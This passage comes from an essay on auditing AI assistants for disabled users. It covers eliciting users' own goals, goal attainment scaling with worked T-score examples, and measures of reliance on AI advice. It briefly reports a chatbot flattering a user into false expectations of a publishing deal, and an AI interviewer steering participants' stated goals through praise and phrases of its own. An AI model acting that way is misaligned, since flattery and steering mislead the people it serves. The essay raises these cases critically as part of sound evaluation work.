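People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted AI help with writing. Their choices were almost unrelated to urgency but correlated at about 0.6 with how much effort the message would take. Afterwards, 66% of them mentioned urgency, although it had featured in only 20% of the reasons they gave at the time. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people conveyed their preferences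 to an AI more accurately through choices than through written instructions. Many did not realise which method worked better for them and handed their decisions to the AI that used the less accurate one.

These results count against relying on what people say, but they concern preferences rather than valued goals. Suppose Mara's log shows that she uses the assistant for whichever messages take the most effort. The log is a good guide to when she'll want a draft, but it doesn't show that she values those messages least. They may include the ones she most wants to write herself. So it makes sense to use behaviour to determine preferences such as length and tone, and to ask users about their goals.

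When the log seems to conflict with what a user says she values, the auditor can ask her why. Mara said in January that speaking for herself mattered most, but in March she used scripts in eight meetings out of ten. She might say that March was a bad month, that she's using scripts to build confidence, or that she no longer minds. The log is consistent with all three answers, but each calls for a different response from the developer.

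### People who have lowered their hopes

Asking works less well when people have learned not to want much. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster, who wrote a book on the subject, illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If Mara's colleagues have talked over her for years, she may say she just wants to get through meetings without embarrassment. A script would achieve that, and auditors going by her answer would count it as a success.

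Correcting her answer would be paternalistic, and it could also be mistaken, because people sometimes adapt their preferences sensibly. For example, someone who loses their sight may come to prefer radio to films without having been deceived.

The best reply is to change the conditions under which people answer, and then to accept what they say. Anthropic's magic-wand question does part of this by setting aside what seems feasible, but it covers only what AI could do. "What would a good working week look like?" also allows answers that don't involve AI. Letting people try things before they decide also helps. In the wheelchair study, Hammond and colleagues let children add goals as their driving improved. Some goals are hard to name until the first one is within reach, though these children may simply have been ready for the next step. If Mara has tried a meeting in which colleagues wait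 for her to finish, and still says she would rather have the script, the auditor should record that as her goal.

People may give modest answers to avoid conflict, as well as because they have low hopes. Rivas Velarde found that participants avoided confrontation to keep social harmony. People with that habit may well not tell a service provider what is wrong with its product, particularly if they depend on it. An interviewer from outside the company that supplies the assistant is more likely to hear complaints.

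### When someone else answers

Some people can't easily speak for themselves, so a parent or carer answers for them. Researchers call this a *proxy* answer. The carer may know the person better than anyone, but the results also affect the carer, whose own needs can influence the answer. For example, an exhausted father may sincerely report that his son's main goal is a calm evening.

Nakamura, Tateyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Integration Therapy for Preschool Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, relied largely on proxies to study ten children aged two to six who had severe autism and intellectual disability. They interviewed parents and gave them questionnaires before and after a course of therapy. The therapist who treated the children also assessed them, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that expectations may have biased the results. However, they measured parents' stress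 on a separate scale. An auditor can similarly separate a carer's goals from those of the person they care for, by asking first what the carer wants for themselves and then what they think the other person wants. Otherwise, the auditor may mistake a benefit to the carer for a benefit to the other person.

Before using a proxy, the auditor should check whether the person can answer in some other way. Hammond and colleagues accepted yes-or-no answers by any method, and gave the children visual aids for reporting their mood and tiredness. But the children rated their goals together with their caregivers, so a single score could be the child's view, the caregiver's or a compromise. It would be better to record who gave each rating and, where both can answer, to keep their ratings separate.

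Studies tend to leave out the people who are hardest to ask about their goals. The Spanish robot trial, for example, excluded anyone who scored below 20 out of 35 on a test of cognitive skills. An auditor can still watch what such people seek out. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the therapist followed the lead of a child who liked the swing, then gave the child chances to control it. Evidence of this kind comes from the child, though it has all the weaknesses of inferring goals from behaviour.

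Mara may need help remembering, but she doesn't need a proxy. Her support worker can remind her that she spoke twice in Tuesday's meeting, and Mara herself then rates whether that was good enough.

### Goals that change through using the AI

People who get a new tool often find new things to do with it, and this is usually welcome. But it can also go badly, as it did for Ji's security guard, whose chatbot flattered him into expecting a publishing contract. A follow-up interview may not distinguish the good cases from the bad, because in both the person sincerely reports a goal they did not have before.

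One way to tell them apart is to trace where the goal came from. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built CoTrace, a tool that uses language models to split a conversation into goals and specific requirements and work out who introduced or influenced each. They applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals overall, but its share grew as the goals became more specific. In simulated conversations, the AI's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the user gave only vague directions. A tired user who types "sort out my week" is leaving a lot for the assistant to decide.

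Kim and colleagues also showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations about planning a trip. Nine noticed things they had missed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". We can't learn much about how people's life goals change from ten frequent AI users planning trips, and the scores on the screen may have swayed them. Still, the procedure suits the definition of a valued goal, because it gives people information about how they came to want something and then lets them reconsider.

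Before Mara starts using the assistant, the auditor would write down her goals in her own words, then ask again every few months without showing her the old list. If "speak for herself" is missing from a later list, the auditor would show her the earlier answer and examples of the scripts she has used since, and ask what changed. She may say she has found better uses for her energy. If her earlier answer surprises her, the goal should stay in the audit while she thinks it over.

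### Goals suggested by the interviewer

Interviewers influence goals too, and a language model can repeat the same influence across tens of thousands of interviews. In the published transcript, the participant compared their ideal role to an orchestra conductor's. Claude called this "a powerful image", asked what had made them feel they were staying in "the conductor role", and kept returning to the comparison until the end of the interview. The participant had come up with the image and still stood by it three months later, but after so much encouragement, it would have been awkward to call it just a passing thought. Claude also introduced its own phrases, telling the participant that they wanted AI to be "a force multiplier".

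A human interviewer may do all of this as well, but a developer can rewrite a language model's instructions and test the effect. For example, the developer could tell the model not to praise answers or offer interpretations, then randomly assign participants to the original or the revised interview. If the two groups name different goals, the interviewer is influencing some of the goals they name.

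The auditor should also keep the person's first answer, word for word, beside the goal they agreed on after follow-up questions. About a week later, someone else can read both back and ask which is closer to what the person wants. Mara might have said at first that she wanted "to stop dreading Tuesdays", and agreed after some discussion that her goal was to speak for herself in meetings. If she now says she dreads Tuesdays because the meeting room is so noisy that she loses track of who is talking, she may need a quieter room more than a better assistant.

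## Scoring progress on a person's own goals

Once the auditor has Mara's goals in writing, they need to find out whether she is getting closer to them. Researchers have spent decades measuring what wheelchairs, hearing aids and other assistive products do for people, but most of their questionnaires cover the device or a fixed list of activities and leave out the user's own goals.

### What the usual questionnaires measure

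*Available Assistive Technology Outcome Measures* (Borgnis, Desideri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of adults and found 53 instruments in use. Of these, 34 appeared in only one study each, which makes results hard to compare. The table shows three of the most common instruments, then three that start from the user's own activities or problems.

| Instrument | Studies | What it measures | Who picks the activities |
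|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology (QUEST 2.0) | 12 | Satisfaction with the device | Nobody: it asks about the device |
| Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale (PIADS) | 9 | How the device has affected the user's life and well-being | The questionnaire |
| Wheelchair Skills Test Questionnaire | 8 | Function: what a wheelchair user can do | The questionnaire |
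| Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM) | 4 | Performance and satisfaction in everyday activities | The user |
| Wheelchair Outcome Measure | 4 | Satisfaction with how chosen activities go | The user |
| Individually Prioritised Problem Assessment | 1 | Difficulty of chosen activities | The user |

Mara could give her assistant the highest ratings on QUEST 2.0 and truthfully report on PIADS that she feels more confident, but neither result would show that she had stopped speaking for herself.

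One of the instruments in the table that let users choose their own goals is only for wheelchairs. The COPM would suit Mara better, and she has already filled it in. Its weakness is that her ratings are impressions, so a 5 in January may not mean the same to her as a 5 in April.

### Writing the scale

*Goal attainment scaling* ties each score to something that people can observe. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health services, and it has since spread to rehabilitation. Turner-Stokes, in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, describes a version that an auditor can follow:

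1. Agree on three or four goals with the person, and a date for reviewing them.
2. Before the help starts, describe the outcome you expect by that date. This is level 0. Then describe what would be somewhat better (+1), much better (+2), somewhat worse (−1) and much worse (−2).
3. Give each goal a weight, if some should count for more than others.
4. Record where the person is now.
5. On the review date, find the level that matches what has happened.

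The starting point is usually scored −1, which leaves room to record a decline. This matters in an audit of AI because an assistant can take away something its user could already do. Turner-Stokes reserves a starting score of −2 for people who could not be doing any worse.

Here is how Mara's scales might look for a review after three months:

| Level | Email: share of messages she answers within two days | Her week: days out of ten that she plans herself | Meetings: number out of ten in which she makes a point in her own words |
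|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 95% or more | 8 or more | 9 or 10 |
| +1 | 80–94% | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 0 (expected) | 65–79% | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |
| −1 (now) | 50–64% | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| −2 | Under 50% | 0 or 1 | 2 or fewer |

Mara would love to speak in every meeting. Nobody expects her to do that within three months, so it goes at +2, which records her ambition without counting anything less as a failure.

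Good scales are hard to write, even with training. Alduraidi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students*, checked the work of five students who had covered the method in class and then had three hours of extra training. The students met 54.5% to 95.4% of the quality criteria, and two fell below the 75% pass mark. They had most trouble describing observable behaviour and keeping each scale to one kind of change. If Mara's third scale combined speaking more often with feeling calmer, the auditor could not score a month in which she spoke more but felt less calm.

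To save time, Turner-Stokes's clinic writes out only level 0 in advance and decides afterwards whether the patient did a little or a lot better or worse. She reports that this was 86–92% accurate against the full method, but recommends writing out all five levels in advance for research. An audit should also write out all five, since a developer who wants a good result could otherwise be generous about what counts as "a little worse".

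### From several goals to one score

Kiresuk and Sherman's formula combines the results:

T = 50 + 10 Σ(w x) / √((1−ρ) Σw² + ρ (Σw)²)

- **x** is the score on a goal, from −2 to +2.
- **w** is the weight of that goal.
- **Σ** means "add up over all the goals".
- **ρ** (rho) is the expected correlation between one person's goal scores. It would be 0 if progress on one goal had nothing to do with progress on another, and 1 if they always moved together. The usual value is 0.3.

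The square root is the standard deviation the weighted sum would have if each score had a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by it adjusts for differences in people's weights and number of goals. Multiplying by 10 and adding 50 then gives a *T-score*, a common format in psychology with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If every goal turns out exactly as expected, T is 50. For someone with only one goal, the formula simplifies to 50 + 10x.

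Suppose Mara's employer, who pays for the assistant, sets the weights by how much working time each goal takes. Email gets 3, running her week gets 2 and speaking for herself gets 1. After three months she answers 85% of her messages on time (+1) and plans five days out of ten (0), but speaks in her own words in only two meetings out of ten (−2).

- Σ(w x) = (3 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (1 × −2) = 1
- Σw² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14
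- (Σw)² = 6² = 36
- T = 50 + 10 / √(0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 36) = 50 + 10 / 4.54 ≈ 52.2

One goal has failed completely, and she now speaks for herself less than she did before she had the assistant. Yet her total is slightly better than expected, and it looks like a big improvement on the 36.8 that the same formula gives for her starting point of −1 on every goal.

The employer's weights are part of the problem because they reverse the order of importance Mara gave the therapist. With equal weights her T-score would be 45.4, and with weights of 1, 2 and 3 in her order it would be 39.0. When a person's goals have moved in opposite directions, weighting matters and an unweighted score isn't good enough. Turner-Stokes says that weighting seldom makes much difference and that unweighted scores are good enough, which may be true across a ward of patients.

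Even with better weights, the total can hide differences between goals. Someone whose three goals have equal weights and scores of +2, 0 and −2 gets a total of 50, the same as someone who met all three goals as expected. An audit must therefore report the result for each goal, the total, and who chose the weights.

### Tessa, a robot that gives reminders

Tessa, a 30 cm tall device that looks like a flowerpot, does part of the same job as Mara's assistant. It speaks reminders at times that the user or a caregiver has entered in an app, so it is more like a talking calendar than a chatbot. *Experiences of Persons With Executive Dysfunction in Disability Care* (van Dam, Gielissen and colleagues, 2022) followed 18 people in the Netherlands who used Tessa at home for three months. All had executive dysfunction (difficulty planning, remembering and starting tasks), and 11 had a brain injury. Each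 person chose one goal with a professional caregiver, such as drinking four glasses of water a day or leaving on time for volunteer work.

After six weeks, 11 of the 18 had reached their goal, and after three months 13 had. Two of the other five had dropped out early because Tessa irritated or stressed them. The remaining three missed messages because they were out or in another part of the house. People who liked Tessa often preferred it to being reminded by staff. One participant, who personally entered the messages, said that when Tessa speaks, "I know I want it myself". Caregivers said that they needed less time for reminders and had more time for subjects such as stress and friendships.

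These results are encouraging for an inexpensive form of help, but the study had no comparison group, and participants reported their own progress, sometimes with their caregiver's help. Visits from researchers, access to a help desk, and the act of choosing a goal may also have contributed to that progress. Because the researchers scored only one goal per person, they could not have caught a problem like Mara's, where progress on one goal hides a loss on another.

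The scale also differed from the standard one, on which reaching the goal scores 0. It ran from −1 for a decline to +2 for reaching the goal, because going beyond the goal made little sense for most of the tasks. Putting Tessa's scores into the standard formula would therefore give a person who reached their goal a T-score of 70 instead of 50.

### Children driving with a brain-computer interface

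Hammond and colleagues used the COPM and goal attainment scaling together in their study of nine severely disabled children and teenagers. The participants had ten goals between them, including driving in a shopping mall and playing tag with friends in the gym. They attended up to 12 training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Therapists divided the goals into 36 subgoals, such as staying still or moving in one direction, and wrote a five-point scale for each.

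| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COPM performance, out of 10 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| COPM satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Goal attainment T-score | 25.3 | 63.4 |

By convention, a change of at least two points on the COPM counts as meaningful, and every participant improved by at least that much. If Mara's rating of her performance in meetings rose from 3 to 5, the change would count, but a rise to 4 would not, because it might reflect only a good day. Meeting the threshold doesn't show what caused the change. The auditor would also disregard a drop from 3 to 2, even though the count of meetings shows a real decline.

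The COPM ratings came from the children and their caregivers and covered the goals they cared about. The therapists' scores complement these ratings by covering observable behaviour. The children met or exceeded 32 of the 36 subgoals, so the improvement was probably not just in how they felt. But a high score on subgoals such as staying still on command doesn't show that a child can drive through a mall.

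It is also unclear how much the children learned to control the interface. Their mental commands did not become measurably more consistent, and their driving skill rose only from 2.4 to 3.6 on an eight-point scale. Reported frustration tended to increase, which neither goal measure would detect. The study had no comparison group, and the families came from clinics that already offered brain-computer interfaces, so they may have been more likely to succeed.

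### Would it have happened anyway?

People often reach their goals without any new technology. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* (Shwayder, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 400 heart patients aged 65 or over. Each patient set one goal, most often about exercise. The researchers then randomly assigned 298 patients to a home exercise programme with an app, a Fitbit and weekly counselling, and 102 to usual care.

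After three months, 80.5% of the patients in the programme had reached or exceeded their goal, but so had 77.6% of the patients in usual care. Without this comparison, the programme would have seemed more effective than it was. The groups differed more in the share of patients who exceeded their goal, which was 52.6% in the programme and 34.2% in usual care. The average T-score was 54.8 in the programme and 51.2 in usual care, a difference of about a third of one level.

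A developer with many users could do something similar by giving half of them the assistant now and the other half in three months. Those still waiting would show how much progress people make without it.

An auditor with only a few users can instead vary when each one starts getting help. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care* (van Dam, Gielissen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the robot Tessa with a planned 30 participants, who receive their usual care for two, three, four or five weeks before the robot arrives. If participants improve soon after it arrives, whichever week that is, practice or the passing of time is a less likely explanation. The trial uses this method to study how much support staff provide, which staff log every day. It will not use the method for personal goals, because the weekly goal ratings begin only when the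 robot arrives, leaving no earlier ratings for comparison.

An auditor could use the same idea with Mara alone by rating all three goals every week from the beginning. She might get email summaries in week 4, calendar help in week 7 and meeting scripts in week 10. If her email improves in week 4 and her speaking declines in week 10, it will be hard to attribute both changes to coincidence. The design works less well if one feature affects several goals, for example if the time she saves on email lets her prepare for meetings.

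### Easy goals and friendly raters

Whoever writes the levels can make success likely by setting easy targets. Turner-Stokes suggests checking the average T-score across many people, which should be about 50. A much higher average suggests that the goals were too cautious. The wheelchair study's average of 63.4 fails this check, though training that worked better than expected would produce the same figure. This ambiguity is behind a criticism, mentioned by Alduraidi and colleagues, that goal attainment scaling may measure how well a clinician predicts an outcome rather than the outcome itself.

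A randomised comparison largely removes the problem if people set their goals before anyone knows which group they will be in, as the heart patients did. Easy goals then raise the scores of both groups. When there is only one person, the weeks before the assistant starts provide the comparison. If Mara is already at level 0 in those weeks, her goal was too easy.

Raters who know which people had the AI, and hope it worked, may see progress that isn't there. In the heart trial, a research assistant helped each patient choose a score without knowing which group the patient was in. The patients must have known their own group, so this was only a partial safeguard.

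High agreement between raters is not enough either, because they may not have scored independently. Budgett, Demnitz-King and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring what matters*, tested the method in a trial with 302 pairs of people with dementia and family carers. The carers' scores agreed almost perfectly with those of the trial's facilitators, at 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the carers and facilitators had discussed the goals together before scoring, so their scores were hardly independent. *Employing Evidence-Based Practices for Children with Autism in Elementary Schools* describes a stricter check, in which research staff used their own observations to rate 26% of the goals that teachers had scored. Their scores matched the teachers' exactly 85.8% of the time.

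For Mara, the auditor could remove the dates from recordings of meetings before and after she got the assistant, shuffle the recordings, and ask a stranger to count the points she makes in her own words in each. In a trial with two groups, the stranger would rate recordings from both without knowing which group each came from.

### Ranks treated as quantities

The five levels are ranks, but the formula adds and multiplies them as if they were amounts. This treats the step from −1 to 0 as equal to the step from +1 to +2. The steps in Mara's meeting scale are about equal in number of meetings, but speaking up in the first few may take far more courage than speaking up in two more later. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists unequal steps and misuse of the T-score among the main criticisms of the method.

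Turner-Stokes replies that if teams set goals without bias, scores from enough patients will follow a normal distribution and can be treated as measurements. But a normal distribution across hundreds of patients doesn't make the steps between scores equal for any one patient.

No study design can make the distances between levels equal, but an auditor can use methods that don't depend on those distances. With two groups, a rank test shows whether people who had the AI tended to end up at higher levels. Shwayder and colleagues used a rank test alongside their T-scores. For one person, the auditor only needs to count the weeks she spent at each level before and after a feature started.

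Comparing T-scores between studies is even riskier, because researchers give the same score different meanings. In Budgett and colleagues' trial, level 0 was the starting point, so a T-score of 50 meant no change. In Turner-Stokes's version, a score of 50 means the person made the expected progress.

Budgett and colleagues also found only weak correlations, from 0.14 to 0.22, between goal scores and changes in quality of life. They take this as a sign that personal goals capture things that general questionnaires miss. It could also mean that reaching these goals did little to improve people's lives overall. An auditor who uses both goal scores and general questionnaires, as Turner-Stokes recommends, can at least see when the results diverge.

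### Few tests with language-model assistants

Very few studies have used goal attainment scaling to judge an assistant built on a language model. The closest is a trial of a home robot for people with dementia, reported by Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*. The robot gives reminders, shows instructions and leads exercises, and the team added a language model so it could hold a conversation. Only three couples supplied goal scores. Their scores rose, but the team was also fixing the robot's navigation and changing its reminders during the trial, so the language model's contribution is unknown.

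The caregivers set the goals after the robot had arrived, and they also rated the results. For one couple, the team lowered the target for an activity from three or four days a week to one, and acknowledges that this helped raise the score. The change was reasonable in a project meant to improve the robot, and the old target may have been unrealistic. But an audit should keep using the original scale alongside any new one, because otherwise a lower target will look like progress. Another couple's goal was that a person at high risk of falling would not get out of bed alone, and its top score is based on two occasions.

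Other work on language models uses narrower measures. *OnGoal* (Coscia, 2025) tested a chat interface that tracks whether the model's answers meet the user's requests. In a writing task with 20 participants, those who used it needed less time and effort than those with an ordinary chat window. *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots* compared coaching styles and found higher ratings for goal attainment with the more directive chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

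*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores a model's advice from 0 (abandons the user's stated goal) to 3 (fully addresses it). The benchmark also scores two other qualities and never averages the three, which avoids the problem with Mara's total. But it rates only the advice, not what happens afterwards. If Mara had asked for a script for Tuesday's meeting, the script could score a 3 and still move her down to −2 on her own scale.

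## Measuring reliance while a person works with the AI

An auditor can tell from goal scores whether Mara is making progress, but not how she uses the assistant. She might check each suggestion carefully, or accept them all and be lucky that most are right. To find out which, the auditor has to compare what she does when the assistant is right with what she does when it is wrong. This is easiest for single pieces of advice that are clearly right or wrong, and most of the research concerns advice of this kind. Longer work, such as writing a report with the assistant's help, needs a different method.

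### Answering before and after the advice

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Psychologists used the same design to study how people take advice from each other, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it with AI. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the person followed the AI or already agreed with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI disagree at first.

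Suppose Mara's assistant marks the emails that need a reply the same day. For a month, the auditor hides each mark until Mara has made up her own mind, then shows it to her and lets her change her answer. Her manager later says which emails really were urgent. These are the results for 200 emails:

| Before Mara sees the advice | Emails | What she then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the assistant are both right | 130 | Keeps her answer | 130 |
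| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| She is wrong and the assistant is right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 |
| She is right and the assistant is wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 8 | 8 |

Researchers calculate several figures from results like these:

- **Agreement rate** is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Mara's is (130 + 10 + 30 + 12) / 200 = 0.91.
- **Switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Mara's is 42 / 60 = 0.70.
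- **Relative AI reliance** covers only the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched. Mara's is 30 / 40 = 0.75.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers only the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm. Mara's is 8 / 20 = 0.40.

Max Schemmer and colleagues devised relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

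Mara gave up 12 of the 20 right answers that the assistant contradicted, even though her agreement rate of 91% suggests that she and the assistant work well together. Tom, an invented colleague, starts with the same answers and gets the same advice, but he accepts all 40 correct suggestions and only 2 of the 20 wrong ones. His agreement rate is also 91% and his switch fraction is also 0.70, but his relative AI reliance is 1.00 and his relative self-reliance is 0.90. He ends up with 188 right answers, while Mara has 168.

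Mara is barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad. She accepted 30 of the 40 correct suggestions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If she had accepted the same 70% of suggestions at random, she would have accepted 28 correct ones and 14 wrong ones on average.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studies advice from language models, measures this as the rate at which people follow correct advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Mara's ratio is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, and a ratio of 1 would mean she followed correct and wrong advice at the same rate. But someone who followed 10% of correct advice and 2% of wrong advice would have a ratio of 5 despite rejecting nearly all the advice, so an auditor should report the two rates as well as the ratio.

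Estimating these rates reliably also takes many cases. Mara's relative self-reliance of 0.40 is based on only 20 emails, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.61. A more accurate assistant makes such cases harder to find. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and Mara 75%, the auditor would need more than 500 emails to find 20 on which she was right and it was wrong. Planting errors in a set of practice emails, with Mara's agreement, would be quicker. But if she noticed that the assistant had become unreliable, she might check it more carefully than she does at work.

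### Different formulas under the same name

Studies also report rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, but they don't all divide by the same thing. Mara's behaviour gives very different results depending on the choice:

| What the researcher divides by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all correct advice | 22 / 30 = 73% | 10 / 170 = 6% |
| Only the cases where one was right and the other wrong, taken separately | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 40 = 25% |
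| All initial disagreements | 12 / 60 = 20% | 10 / 60 = 17% |

The 73% includes the 10 emails on which Mara and the assistant made the same mistake. She accepted wrong advice on those, but she would have been wrong without it too.

These formulas reflect competing ideas of what to measure. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments into three groups. Ten take a "traditional" view, which considers only whether the person's final answer follows correct advice and avoids wrong advice. Ten take an "appropriateness" view, which also considers the person's first answer and uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Two take a "dominance" view, which considers whether the AI's influence changes decisions for better or worse. The views also use conflicting terms. When Mara drops a wrong answer for the assistant's correct one, this counts as correct AI reliance under the appropriateness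 view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

Even with a shared formula, the evidence would have gaps beyond the shortage of experienced users. Nearly half of the experiments gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise, seven used a simulated AI, and most measured isolated decisions.

For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

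Suppose Mara thinks a report will take her 2 hours, the assistant says 6, and she settles on 5. The weight is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the assistant's. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If the report takes 3 hours, Mara's estimate was closer before she listened to the assistant. An auditor should therefore compare the error in her first estimate with the error in her last one.

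### Following the AI too often or at the wrong times

Mara's results seem contradictory. She got 168 emails right with the assistant but would have got 170 by copying it every time, which suggests she should follow it more. However, she made the same mistake as the assistant on 22 emails and rejected its correct advice on only 10, which suggests she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces contradictions like this because it mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

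They separate the two by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. The comparison needs four scores, which for Mara are numbers of right answers:

- **R∅** is the best score from a blanket rule, either always keeping her own answer (150) or always taking the assistant's (170). It is therefore 170.
- **R** is the score from choosing the better answer each time, which is 190.
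- **B** is the score she actually gets, 168.
- **Rᵐ** is the best score open to someone who follows the assistant exactly as often as she does when they disagree. That describes Tom, so it is 188.

The most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case is Δ = R − R∅ = 20. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of this:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (190 − 188) / 20 = 0.10

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (188 − 168) / 20 = 1.00

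The ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant in 40 of the 60 disagreements, and Mara follows it in 42. She loses 2 right answers by following it slightly too often and 20 by following it on the wrong emails. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes might lead her to follow it less, but it wouldn't help her spot the mistakes. She would probably benefit more from seeing the sentence in each email that makes it urgent.

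The score of 190 rests on the optimistic assumption that Mara could always tell from the email who was right. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best rule for each group. For Mara, the rules might be to trust the assistant on invoices but not on messages from colleagues.

They used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but showed that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

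In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that they would have done best to follow it every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that such an experiment is a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. An audit with Δ close to zero would have the same problem. Mara would have almost nothing to gain from checking the assistant, and dividing her losses by such a small Δ would make them look enormous.

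The two-step design might make people think harder than they normally would, because they have to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Their reliance would then look better than it is. The remaining experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, is somewhat reassuring, because the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Answering first may still make a difference to someone sorting emails in a hurry.

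### Clinicians who ignored good advice

Experts might rely on AI differently from novices, because they have more reason to trust their own answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, who diagnosed real past cases, saw an AI's opinion, and then gave a final diagnosis. In most of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 70% or 80% of the time.

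Two of the studies show how little an agreement rate can reveal:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Diagnoses that clinicians changed after seeing the AI's | 6% | 24% |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 |

*Self-anchoring bias* compares how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice with how often they accepted the correction. *Automation bias* compares how often they gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one with how often they kept the right one. Both are odds ratios, so a figure above 1 means the error was more common than the right response.

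The radiologists reading the MRI scans agreed with the AI mainly because they had already reached the same diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually ignored it. Their caution is understandable, since the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 79% of the time without it, but they still missed many chances to correct their mistakes. The X-ray results are much less certain because they come from only seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images each.

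*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled results from the same group of studies. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time, and overall they were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. These were online exercises with no patient waiting, and clinicians might behave differently on a ward. Still, an auditor who looked only for over-reliance would have missed the main problem. Researchers seem prone to the same oversight. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the experiments measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

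Both papers also calculate a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which clinicians accepted the AI's correction or resisted its mistake. It also counts cases in which they and the AI agreed, if the clinicians became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The papers describe the same calculation, but for the same study of heart tracings, Campagner and colleagues report a score of 0.52 and Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17. On the scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, 0.52 is "very good" and 0.17 is "insufficient". An auditor who uses a combined score should publish the counts behind it, as in the table of Mara's emails, so that others can recalculate it.

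Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of how Guo and colleagues define reliance, as the overall rate at which people follow the AI. But their discrimination loss does account for failures to reject wrong advice, because it rises whenever someone accepts advice they could have recognised as wrong.

### Work with no single answer to accept

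Much of what people do with a chat assistant doesn't fit the two-step design. Suppose Mara asks whether she should request more time for a project. The assistant gives arguments on both sides and suggests she should. She decides not to, but repeats one of its arguments to her manager. She has rejected the recommendation but used part of the reasoning, so an auditor can't just record the advice as accepted or declined.

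Ibrahim and colleagues give several reasons why measures of acceptance fail for conversations with a language model. People go back and forth with the model, so there may be no single moment of decision. They can use one sentence of an answer and reject the next. The model can also affect how they frame a problem before it recommends anything, and much personal advice has no agreed right answer to check against.

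They suggest comparing the user's drafts with the final version, tracking whether early suggestions shape later choices, and recording whether people open the sources they are given. These are useful clues, but comparing texts can mislead. Mara might keep the assistant's sentence after thinking hard about it, or reword one of its ideas without ever questioning it.

### Counting the steps that AI saves

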